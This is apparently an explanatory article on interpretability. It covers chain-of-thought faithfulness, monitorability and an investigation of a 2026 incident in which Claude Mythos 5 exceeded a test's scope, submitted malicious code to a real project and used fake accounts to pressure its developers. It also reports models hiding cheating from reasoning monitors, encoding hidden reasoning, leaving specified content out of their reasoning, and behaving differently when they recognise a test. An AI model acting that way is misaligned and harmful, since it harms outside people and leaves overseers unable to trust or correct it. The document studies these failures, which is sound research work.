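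The researchers also used the mechanism to find inputs that would cause the model to make mistakes. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" in files that list changes to computer code, where a line's count may need to start after them. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the newline prediction, although the line was no longer than before. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested left the newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it were mostly related to code, and strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to lower the newline's probability more.

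The account does not cover how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models. They found such curves for quantities the model can compute from the token itself, but not for quantities that require combining information across positions or extracting meaning. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

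### What one token's explanation leaves out

At each newline, Haiku records the width of the line it just finished. Boundary heads use this record near the end of the next line, perhaps ten tokens later. An explanation of the first word after the newline could correctly leave out the width, since it may have no effect on that word. Likewise, the "rabbit" features need not affect "His", the first word of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found those features by starting from "rabbit", after seeing how the line ended.

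Most circuit methods explain one token at a time, so they can miss a computation whose effect comes later. How often this matters is uncertain. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes pre-caching, in which a model computes something now because it will help predict a later token, from "breadcrumbs", in which information that helps predict the next token happens to help with later ones too. It found little pre-caching in GPT-2 but more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than features directly useful for the next token.

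How far ahead a model prepares also depends on its task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also held substantial information about later steps. A token-by-token explanation may therefore miss little on ordinary prose but much more on a task with a distant goal.

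Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting an attribution graph from something broader than a token, such as a direction in the activations that represents refusing a request. This could help when no single word reveals what the model is doing. Researchers must find the direction first, and few have tried this approach.

### When one token decides the answer

A whole answer raises a further difficulty, because each token the model outputs becomes part of the context for the next. The probability of an answer with n tokens is

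p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token n | all earlier tokens)

where everything also depends on the prompt. Even a perfect explanation of the last factor would leave the others unexplained.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a model that has to name the British head of state and begins by stating the current year. With invented probabilities, the two branches might look like this:

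| Year the model writes | Probability | Then "Queen Elizabeth" | Then "King Charles" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Before the model writes the year, the chance that it will name Elizabeth is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.03, or 0.41. Once it has written "2021", the chance is 0.98. Someone who examined only the name would see a high probability and could trace it to "2021" in the context. But the model was more likely to write "2024", and a different random number at that step would probably have led to King Charles.

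Bigelow and colleagues searched for such forks in answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At every token of an answer, they considered up to ten alternatives that each had a probability of at least 5%. They had the model finish the text 30 times from each alternative and recorded the final answers. They weighted the results by probability to get the expected mix of final answers at each point, then used a statistical test to look for sudden changes in that mix.

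The study covered 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The test found at least one sudden change in 63% of answers on a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% on a set of broad knowledge questions and none on a simple puzzle about flipping coins. In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia", the first name of an actress born on June 19, 1967. Almost every continuation then ended with Mia Sara. Some sudden changes came at less obvious tokens, such as an opening bracket in a mathematics problem.

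Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a person who accidentally said "hole" instead of "hotel" would be unlikely to change the story to match, but that language models may decide what to say as they go. The couplet results show that this isn't true of every model and task. Forks don't rule out planning, since a model could have planned one ending and then abandoned it after an unexpected token.

### Resampling a chain of reasoning

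Resampling from every token takes a lot of computation. Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens for each answer they analysed, and long chains of thought would need far more. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, worked with whole sentences instead. They studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, averaging 144 sentences, or 4,208 tokens, each. If one attribution graph takes an hour to understand, explaining every token in one average solution would take about two years of full-time work.

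For each sentence, the researchers had the model finish the solution 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement sentence. They kept only the replacements that differed in meaning from the original. A sentence counted as important if the two sets of final answers differed.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated that five digits of four bits each make 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer declined over several sentences. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The count is 19 because the first 6 is written as 110 in binary, without a leading zero.

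An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. It misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the calculation that the sentence leads to. Across the 20 solutions, forced answers changed most after calculations. Resampling gave more weight to sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work, probably because the calculations often followed from the plan however the model worded it.

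Bogdan and colleagues compared these results with a second measure, for which they stopped later tokens from attending to a given sentence and recorded how much the predictions changed. The two measures were positively correlated for 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Some difference is expected, because blocking attention is meant to isolate a sentence's direct effect, while resampling includes everything that follows from it. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that does not normally occur.

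Resampling can show that a sentence changed the likely answer without access to the network's activations, but it can't explain why the model wrote that sentence or how the network used it. In one physics problem, Bigelow and colleagues found that the answer depended on whether the model wrote "9", which had a probability of 54%, or "8", which had 29%. Explaining those probabilities would still require looking inside the network. Resampling can also miss a sentence that the model did use. If the model would have pointed out a mistake two sentences later anyway, removing the sentence that first pointed it out will hardly change the final answers, just as removing a name mover hardly matters when a backup head takes over.

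## The model's own account of its answer

People who want to know how a chatbot got its answer usually ask it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. Their trace of the same sum instead showed separate paths for the answer's approximate size and its last digit, with no carrying.

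Haiku writes such a description the way it writes everything else, one token at a time, with the question and its own answer in the context. Training adjusted its parameters to make human text more probable, and people who explain how they added two numbers write about carrying. That process never compared the explanation with the network's activations. People who rate a chatbot's answers can't make the comparison either, because they see only the text.

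The architecture allows an accurate account. While Haiku writes its description, its attention heads can still read activations from the position where it chose "95", and a network could learn to base its description on them. A description counts as introspection only if changing the internal state it describes would change the description. If the network had learned to describe carrying from textbooks, its description would be the same however it had added the numbers.

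### Planted hints

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer. Because this text comes first, it can affect the answer, but it may still leave out whatever determined the answer. Researchers check for such omissions by adding something to the prompt to influence the answer and seeing whether the chain of thought mentions it.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models misleading cues, such as an answer credited to an authority. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, the cues systematically changed the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Young reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged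 the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions, in four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. If the answer changes to that option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Have another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the written reasoning depends on the hint.

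The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. As a second method, Young searched the reasoning for telltale phrases and used a panel of three models only if the search found none.

| What the hint says | Acknowledged, according to the judge | According to the phrase search and panel |
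|---|---|---|
| You chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows how the scoring method affects the result. A chain of thought can mention the professor and still present the choice as the result of its own analysis. The phrase search counts that as an acknowledgement, but the judge was asked whether the conclusion rested on the hint. For DeepSeek-R1, even the judge's figure was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier 39%. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. These percentages therefore depend on the test as well as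 the model, as the faithfulness scores of circuits do. The procedure also did not include a run with a neutral sentence in place of the hint, so some of the answers may have changed by chance.

Users often see only the final answer, which omits more than the reasoning does. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where the model gave the hinted answer. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of the 819 final answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained any of these words. The reasoning figures may be too high, because the search terms include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in thousands of tokens of reasoning. Young, however, considers the search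 conservative because it misses paraphrases. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will miss many hints that the reasoning mentions.

Models also leave things out when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions with illogical steps that the models did not acknowledge. In a separate chat, the researchers asked the models to check their own solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, flagged an illogical step in all 13 solutions where a person had confirmed one. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so the perfect score is much weaker evidence of awareness. A judgement in a second chat also can't show what the network represented when it wrote the step.

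### When training changes the text

Young suspects that these omissions come from training that rewards only the final answer. Such training does not directly reward complete reasoning. Young also describes a finding by Chen and colleagues that models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned those hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning a less reliable account of its behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing it, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an apparent improvement.

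A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by not cheating or by not writing about the cheating. Training favours whichever change lowers the penalty without reducing reward elsewhere, so cheating that still earns reward tends to persist while mentions of it disappear. Baker and colleagues recommend against applying strong training pressure directly to chains of thought. Their result is also a reason to be cautious about using a chain of thought as evidence, since the absence of any mention of cheating may only mean that training has changed what the model writes.

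### Reasoning that has to be on the page

A chain of thought can still be informative, because a model can't do some tasks without one. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it outputs a token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results into the context and read them back later, so the written steps are part of the computation.

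Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by altering the text. If the answer stays the same after someone corrupts a step, the model probably didn't need that step. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and found that the text's effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. A step's position may matter too. Young cites studies in which models often settled on an answer early and kept writing, and in which the last part of a chain had less and less effect on the answer.

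Even when a model has to write down its reasoning, a person may not be able to read it. Roger and Greenblatt showed that models can encode reasoning in text that appears to say something else.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless recommends monitoring chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, while accepting that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring without fully explaining the answer, because the incriminating part only has to appear somewhere in the text. The paper also warns that this source of evidence may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

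*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some have weakened faster than the team expected.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems estimated to take at most about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.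 AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

The mathematics result shows what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing out its steps, which may differ from what it does when it can write them. Observers could once assume fairly safely that a model's answer to a 20-minute problem depended on the steps it wrote down. The result weakens that assumption, which now needs testing for the newest models.

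### Reading words the model has not written

As more reasoning stays inside the network, it becomes more useful to check a model's account of itself against its activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published experiments on this kind of introspection in October 2025. In the basic test, researchers tell a model that someone may have placed a thought in its activations, add a pattern of activations that represents a chosen concept, and ask what the model notices. To obtain a pattern for lightning, for example, they record the residual stream just before the model answers "Tell me about lightning" and subtract the average for many other concepts. Because they chose the concept, they can check whether the model's report is accurate.

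Anthropic researchers built on this work in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026). They wanted to find the concepts a model could put into words, including ones it never outputs. Their tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), estimates how the stream in a middle layer affects the words the model might produce, now or later.

The researchers work out how a small change to the stream at a given layer would alter the final stream at the same position and at later ones. They average this effect over positions in a thousand prompts to get one table of numbers, J, for each layer. For a recorded stream h, the lens then gives every word in the vocabulary a score:

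score(word) = w(word) · (J × h)

where w(word) is the stored vector that the network uses to calculate the word's logit, and a rescaling step is left out. Averaging over many prompts separates a general tendency to produce a word from an effect peculiar to one context.

The same arithmetic allows an intervention. Suppose the stream has only two entries, (0.9, 0.1), and the lens gives "spider" the direction (2, 0) and "ant" the direction (0, 2). The scores are 1.8 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", and swapping the two entries reverses the scores. In the real network, a swap exchanges how much of each of two such directions the stream contains and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged.

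Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became "6". On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the concept changed the answer to match 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

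The "spider" direction might already contain a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap would bypass the reasoning. The researchers tested this by comparing the swap with a direct swap of the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer.

As with edited facts, being able to change an answer in this way doesn't show that the model normally produces it that way. The researchers therefore built a separate representation of each intermediate concept from averaged activations, and split it into a part the lens could express and a remainder. The lens part explained only 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder had the intended effect on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also kept the remainder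 from affecting the lens part. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the concepts the lens picks out to reach its answer, at least for questions of this kind.

The lens directions also control what a model reports. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 output "Soccer", but after the researchers swapped directions, it output "Rugby". This is less surprising, since the researchers defined the directions by their effect on output. In the test of injected thoughts, they added the "lightning" direction while the model read the user's message. When asked later, the model reported lightning, though it had not yet written the word. It named the injected concept in most trials.

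In some control runs, the researchers injected no thought but started the model's reply with a claim to have detected one. The most likely next word was "elephant", which had already appeared in the lens output while the model was reading the prompt. So a model's report can reflect something inside the network and still be wrong about where it came from.

### Computation that the model can't report

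The J-space is the study's name for the states that a small number of lens directions can express. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, in a band of layers that starts about a third of the way through the network and ends shortly before the output. They account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. Much of the network's computation therefore happens outside the J-space, and the researchers looked for tasks that don't depend on it.

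In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage that did not name its language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal representation, it identified the passage as French. Its example of a famous author in the passage's language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But its continuation of the passage was still in fluent Spanish. The model evidently used information about the language in two ways, and the swap affected only one of them.

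The result was even clearer for line breaks, which an earlier Anthropic study had traced to a curve that represents the character count. While the model continued a passage with lines of limited width, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". The same swap then changed the answer to "65".

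This suggests how an account like Haiku's could go wrong. A network can use a quantity in a routine calculation and put it in a reportable form only when someone asks. Even a correct report of the quantity doesn't explain how the network computed it. The answer "46" gives the right length but leaves out the curve and the attention heads that compare the length with the line width. This is still a hypothesis for 36 + 59, since the line-break evidence comes from a different task and a later model.

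The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was likely to output next. The strongest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests and grammar judgements barely changed. On school mathematics problems, the ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which supports the view that written steps can replace internal ones. Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers that without the J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is a stronger claim than these mixed results warrant.

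Removing the directions also changed how models described experience. Asked for a stream of consciousness, Sonnet 4.5 normally used the language of feeling and sensation, but without the directions its descriptions became detached and mechanical. Its description of a person opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance changed in the same way. The J-space therefore seems to support rich descriptions of experience in general, and the result can't establish whether the model's descriptions of itself are true.

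A training experiment tested the link between what a model would say and what it does. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 mid-task, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical considerations. They tested it without interruption on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invention as real. Removing 176 lens directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. In a second test, which used role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

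The word "workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once. The study claims that the J-space has a similar function, not that a transformer has the brain's architecture. It takes no position on whether models have subjective experience. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, note that the study's report changed while it was being written, partly in response to their questions.

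The lens is only a partial check on a model's account. It covers only concepts with single-token names, and its top words sometimes make no sense to the researchers. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, and they warn that well-practised bad behaviour might bypass it, so a reading that shows no sign of such behaviour doesn't rule it out.

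Opus 4.5 answers "(4 + 17) \* 2 + 7 =" correctly in a single step, with no written working. 21 appears first in the lens, then 42 a few layers later, and finally 49, which is the order the calculation requires. Separate patching experiments confirmed that these layers matter. But the lens doesn't show how the network added 4 and 17. In another experiment, which swapped countries, months, animals and number words, the number words appeared most weakly in the lens, and swapping them worked poorly. The researchers don't know whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a form that the lens can't read.

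## Investigating why a model misbehaved

In July 2026, the UK's AISI tested the hacking skills of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unconnected to the test, then used fake accounts to press the developers to accept it. The developers refused, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

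Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people or organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), the instructions in the worst run mistakenly ruled out the intended solution, and the model tried permitted methods first. This helps to explain why the model looked for another solution, but not why it attacked strangers.

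Mythos 5 called the developers "personas" and wrote that they were part of the exercise. If it had concluded this, it attacked because of a factual mistake. But a chain of thought can leave out or misstate what produced an answer, so we can't tell from the text alone. When explaining other incidents, Anthropic had already overstated how much it knew about its models' beliefs. In July it said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

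### Replaying the attack

When a long run fills the model's context, the software has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. In AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited such a summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They inserted up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the responses to its actions.

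The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim", which carried the model's earlier claim forward as if it were established. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones in every replay. The attacks continued, so the misleading words can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic replayed the run from other points. The table combines AISI's results with Anthropic's figures as Bot Mutiny reports them.

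| Starting point | Change to the text | Attack began or continued |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run (Anthropic) | None | 83% |
| Early in the run (Anthropic) | The model's own reasoning notes that its actions might harm real people | 13% |
| Just before submission (AISI) | 16 statements about the maintainer and the internet | 100% |
| Just before submission (AISI) | The same 16 statements and a section stating "do not attack" | 12% |
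| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | None | 98% |
| Middle or late in the attack (Anthropic) | The transcript shows that the developers are real | 95% |

Each AISI row is based on 25 replays, and AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it. Like patching, these experiments give causal results, but the researchers changed text instead of activations. The results suggest that an early thought about harm would probably have prevented the attack. Later, facts about the maintainer made little difference, but an explicit order usually stopped the attack.

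Anthropic proposes that a kind of "momentum" leads the model to continue a course of action because it has already begun it. Some support comes from Anthropic's September assessment of a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A reminder of the task's scope stopped the model in 90% of replays if it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. However, the same decline would appear if the model gave less weight to any instruction that came earlier in the context.

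The rows of the table differ in what was edited as well as when. The successful early edit changed the model's reasoning, while the unsuccessful later ones changed the facts it was given. In the September case, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, about the same as without the evidence. So facts may have little effect even early on unless the model's reasoning connects them to harm.

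### Questioning the model separately

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave Mythos 5 the edited summaries and asked about the attack instead of letting it continue. With about four of the 16 statements added, it said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked just as often as before. So the attack can't be explained simply by the model lacking information or being unable to draw the right conclusion from it.

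Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Mythos 5 may not have known it was harming someone while it attacked, even if it recognizes the harm when asked, because a question can prompt a computation that would not otherwise have happened. In one case, a model put the length of a line into a reportable form only after someone asked for it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without detailed information about the training.

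The researchers also listed 15 kinds of argument in the model's answers that they judged clearly invalid. The most common, at 90%, was that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant was a sign that the project was a planted target, although many human developers keep such files. Another, at 12%, was that dates in 2026 were evidence of a simulation, although Mythos 5 was itself a 2026 model. Every invalid argument they observed favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable.

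Järviniemi and colleagues see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on what would let it finish the task. They add that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Their evidence doesn't exclude a simpler explanation, which is that a model trained mostly in simulated environments might expect a simulation everywhere and so err in the same direction whatever it was trying to do. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a task that the model is allowed to continue only if its target is real. If motivated reasoning causes the errors, they should then favour "real".

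Anthropic's September assessment offers some evidence that context shaped how the model interpreted the results it saw. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the package incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said it was dealing with a real system after only about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap may have been reasonable, because the original prompt had wrongly told the model that it had no internet access, and the copies saw no earlier context.

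Pausing the run to ask Mythos 5 about possible harm gave a more telling result. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged a possible real-world effect in about 88% of answers. Much later it did so in almost none, even though it had seen more signs of a real system by then. It acknowledged harm in 27% of answers when the question was described as a private note, and in 13% otherwise. Its answers evidently depended on more than the evidence, but these results don't show which answers, if any, matched what was guiding its actions.

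### What the activations added

AISI's account relies heavily on what the models wrote, and Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify this. In September, Anthropic also looked at activations with two tools. One of them, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. Like the J-lens, it produces scores for single words.

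The other tool describes activations in whole paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. They found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, but nothing in the procedure directly rewards a description for being true.

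For the package incident, these tools "weakly suggested" that some of Mythos 5's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state warranted. Anthropic warns that the tools' descriptions can include invented details, and it gives more weight to findings on which both tools agree. It trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, but these are the model's own words, whose reliability is in question. The claim that Mythos 5 secretly recognised the danger remains a conjecture.

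### From the behaviour to its origin

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that allowed a task to continue, whether or not the evidence supported it. Anthropic, which could examine the training itself, found no single root cause. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for reward, did contain biased reasoning, but it did not become more common as training progressed. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the bias on a separate test, which may point to a remedy but does not necessarily reveal the original cause.

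XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic give different explanations for why newer models behaved much better. AISI ran 100 simulated scenarios several times each. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped. AISI thinks the newer models may have held back because they recognised a test. The newer Anthropic models mentioned the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

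Two models can both score zero for different reasons. Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 ever attempted delivery, but GPT-5.5's main reason for holding back, according to its chain of thought, was that the attack faced practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mainly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If those stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack when the obstacles are smaller.

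### A search with a known answer

Nobody can check a theory about Mythos 5 against the correct answer. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) created a case with a known answer by giving a model a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in these scores, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of the biases and trained it not to reveal what it was doing. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, so it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it had read that reward models score highly, rather than a list of separate habits.

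The teams knew nothing about this training. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data all found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

This is good evidence that an audit can find a hidden cause, but it is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular. The successful teams had both the parameters and the data, so comparing them with the fourth team doesn't show which mattered. The data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the biases the model exploited. When a tendency arises gradually from many ordinary training tasks, the data may contain no such documents. Anthropic's search for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning is closer to that situation.

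Later work removed some of this advantage. On an automated test that also used a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents did better with their tool for describing activations than without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. The tool also helped in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release by revealing cases where the model represented that it was being tested but did not mention it in its output. The researchers confirmed these findings with independent methods.

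An auditor who already knows what to look for may do better with a simpler tool. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared ways of detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations outperformed classifiers built from a few autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of message. A classifier trained on activations can use any pattern that separates its examples, even one that means nothing to a person. But it needs labelled examples, which the teams in the auditing game didn't have because they didn't know what they were looking for.

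### How much researchers need to understand

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that researchers must learn to interpret models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. His main reason is that a deceptive model could behave well in every test. He compares the goal to a brain scan for AI and hopes that interpretability will reliably detect most problems by 2027. That target now looks distant, since Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's in the package incident.

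In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject mechanistic interpretability as a research programme. They argue that large models are complex systems, like brains or the weather, whose behaviour doesn't reduce to a few mechanisms that a person can follow. They doubt that a short explanation could compress an enormous number of parameters without losing what matters, and they say that years of work have produced little of practical use. They prefer to start from patterns across the whole network that correspond to traits such as honesty, and to use those patterns to monitor and control models.

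Hendrycks and Hiscott's compression argument is a strong reason to doubt that a complete account is possible. Even if most individual neurons are readable, a large model may use hundreds of thousands of them for one token. The argument is weaker for narrower questions, since an auditor checking whether a model has a hidden objective doesn't need to know how it adds two numbers. The approach they prefer also shares a weakness with fact editing, because a pattern that can control a behaviour may not be what normally produces it.

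In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team turned from complete reverse-engineering, where progress had disappointed it, to problems whose solution would make AI safer. Researchers choose a task that measures progress on such a problem, try the simplest method first, and use a more elaborate one only if it does better. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team also moved towards partial methods with practical tests.

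The best objection to this approach is that a practical test covers only failures that someone has thought of. Anthropic, for example, had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as a risk of interpretability. The pragmatic researchers can fairly answthat a complete account would remove this risk but no one has one, and that an incomplete account is worse without a practical test.

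The evidence from Mythos 5 favors the pragmatic side for now. Replays with edited text produced the clearest causal findings, while the activation tools gave only weak hints. But more replays may not solve one problem. Anthropic found that monitors that read the model's chain of thought would have missed the package incident, because they relied on its reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A classifier that reads activations could avoid this error. To train one, researchers would need examples in which they already know whether the model represents its target as a real person, which the Mythos 5 investigators could not establish.

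## Whether trust in a medical answer requires an explanation

Most people who rely on a language model can't investigate it the way AISI and Anthropic investigated Mythos 5. They have one answer and must decide whether to act on it. Suppose a doctor asks a model what sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, acts on. The correct answer is G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this question as an example in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. A model may answer it correctly on one run and name a different mutant, G12D, on the next. The two answers differ by one letter and sound equally confident.

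### What the probability measures

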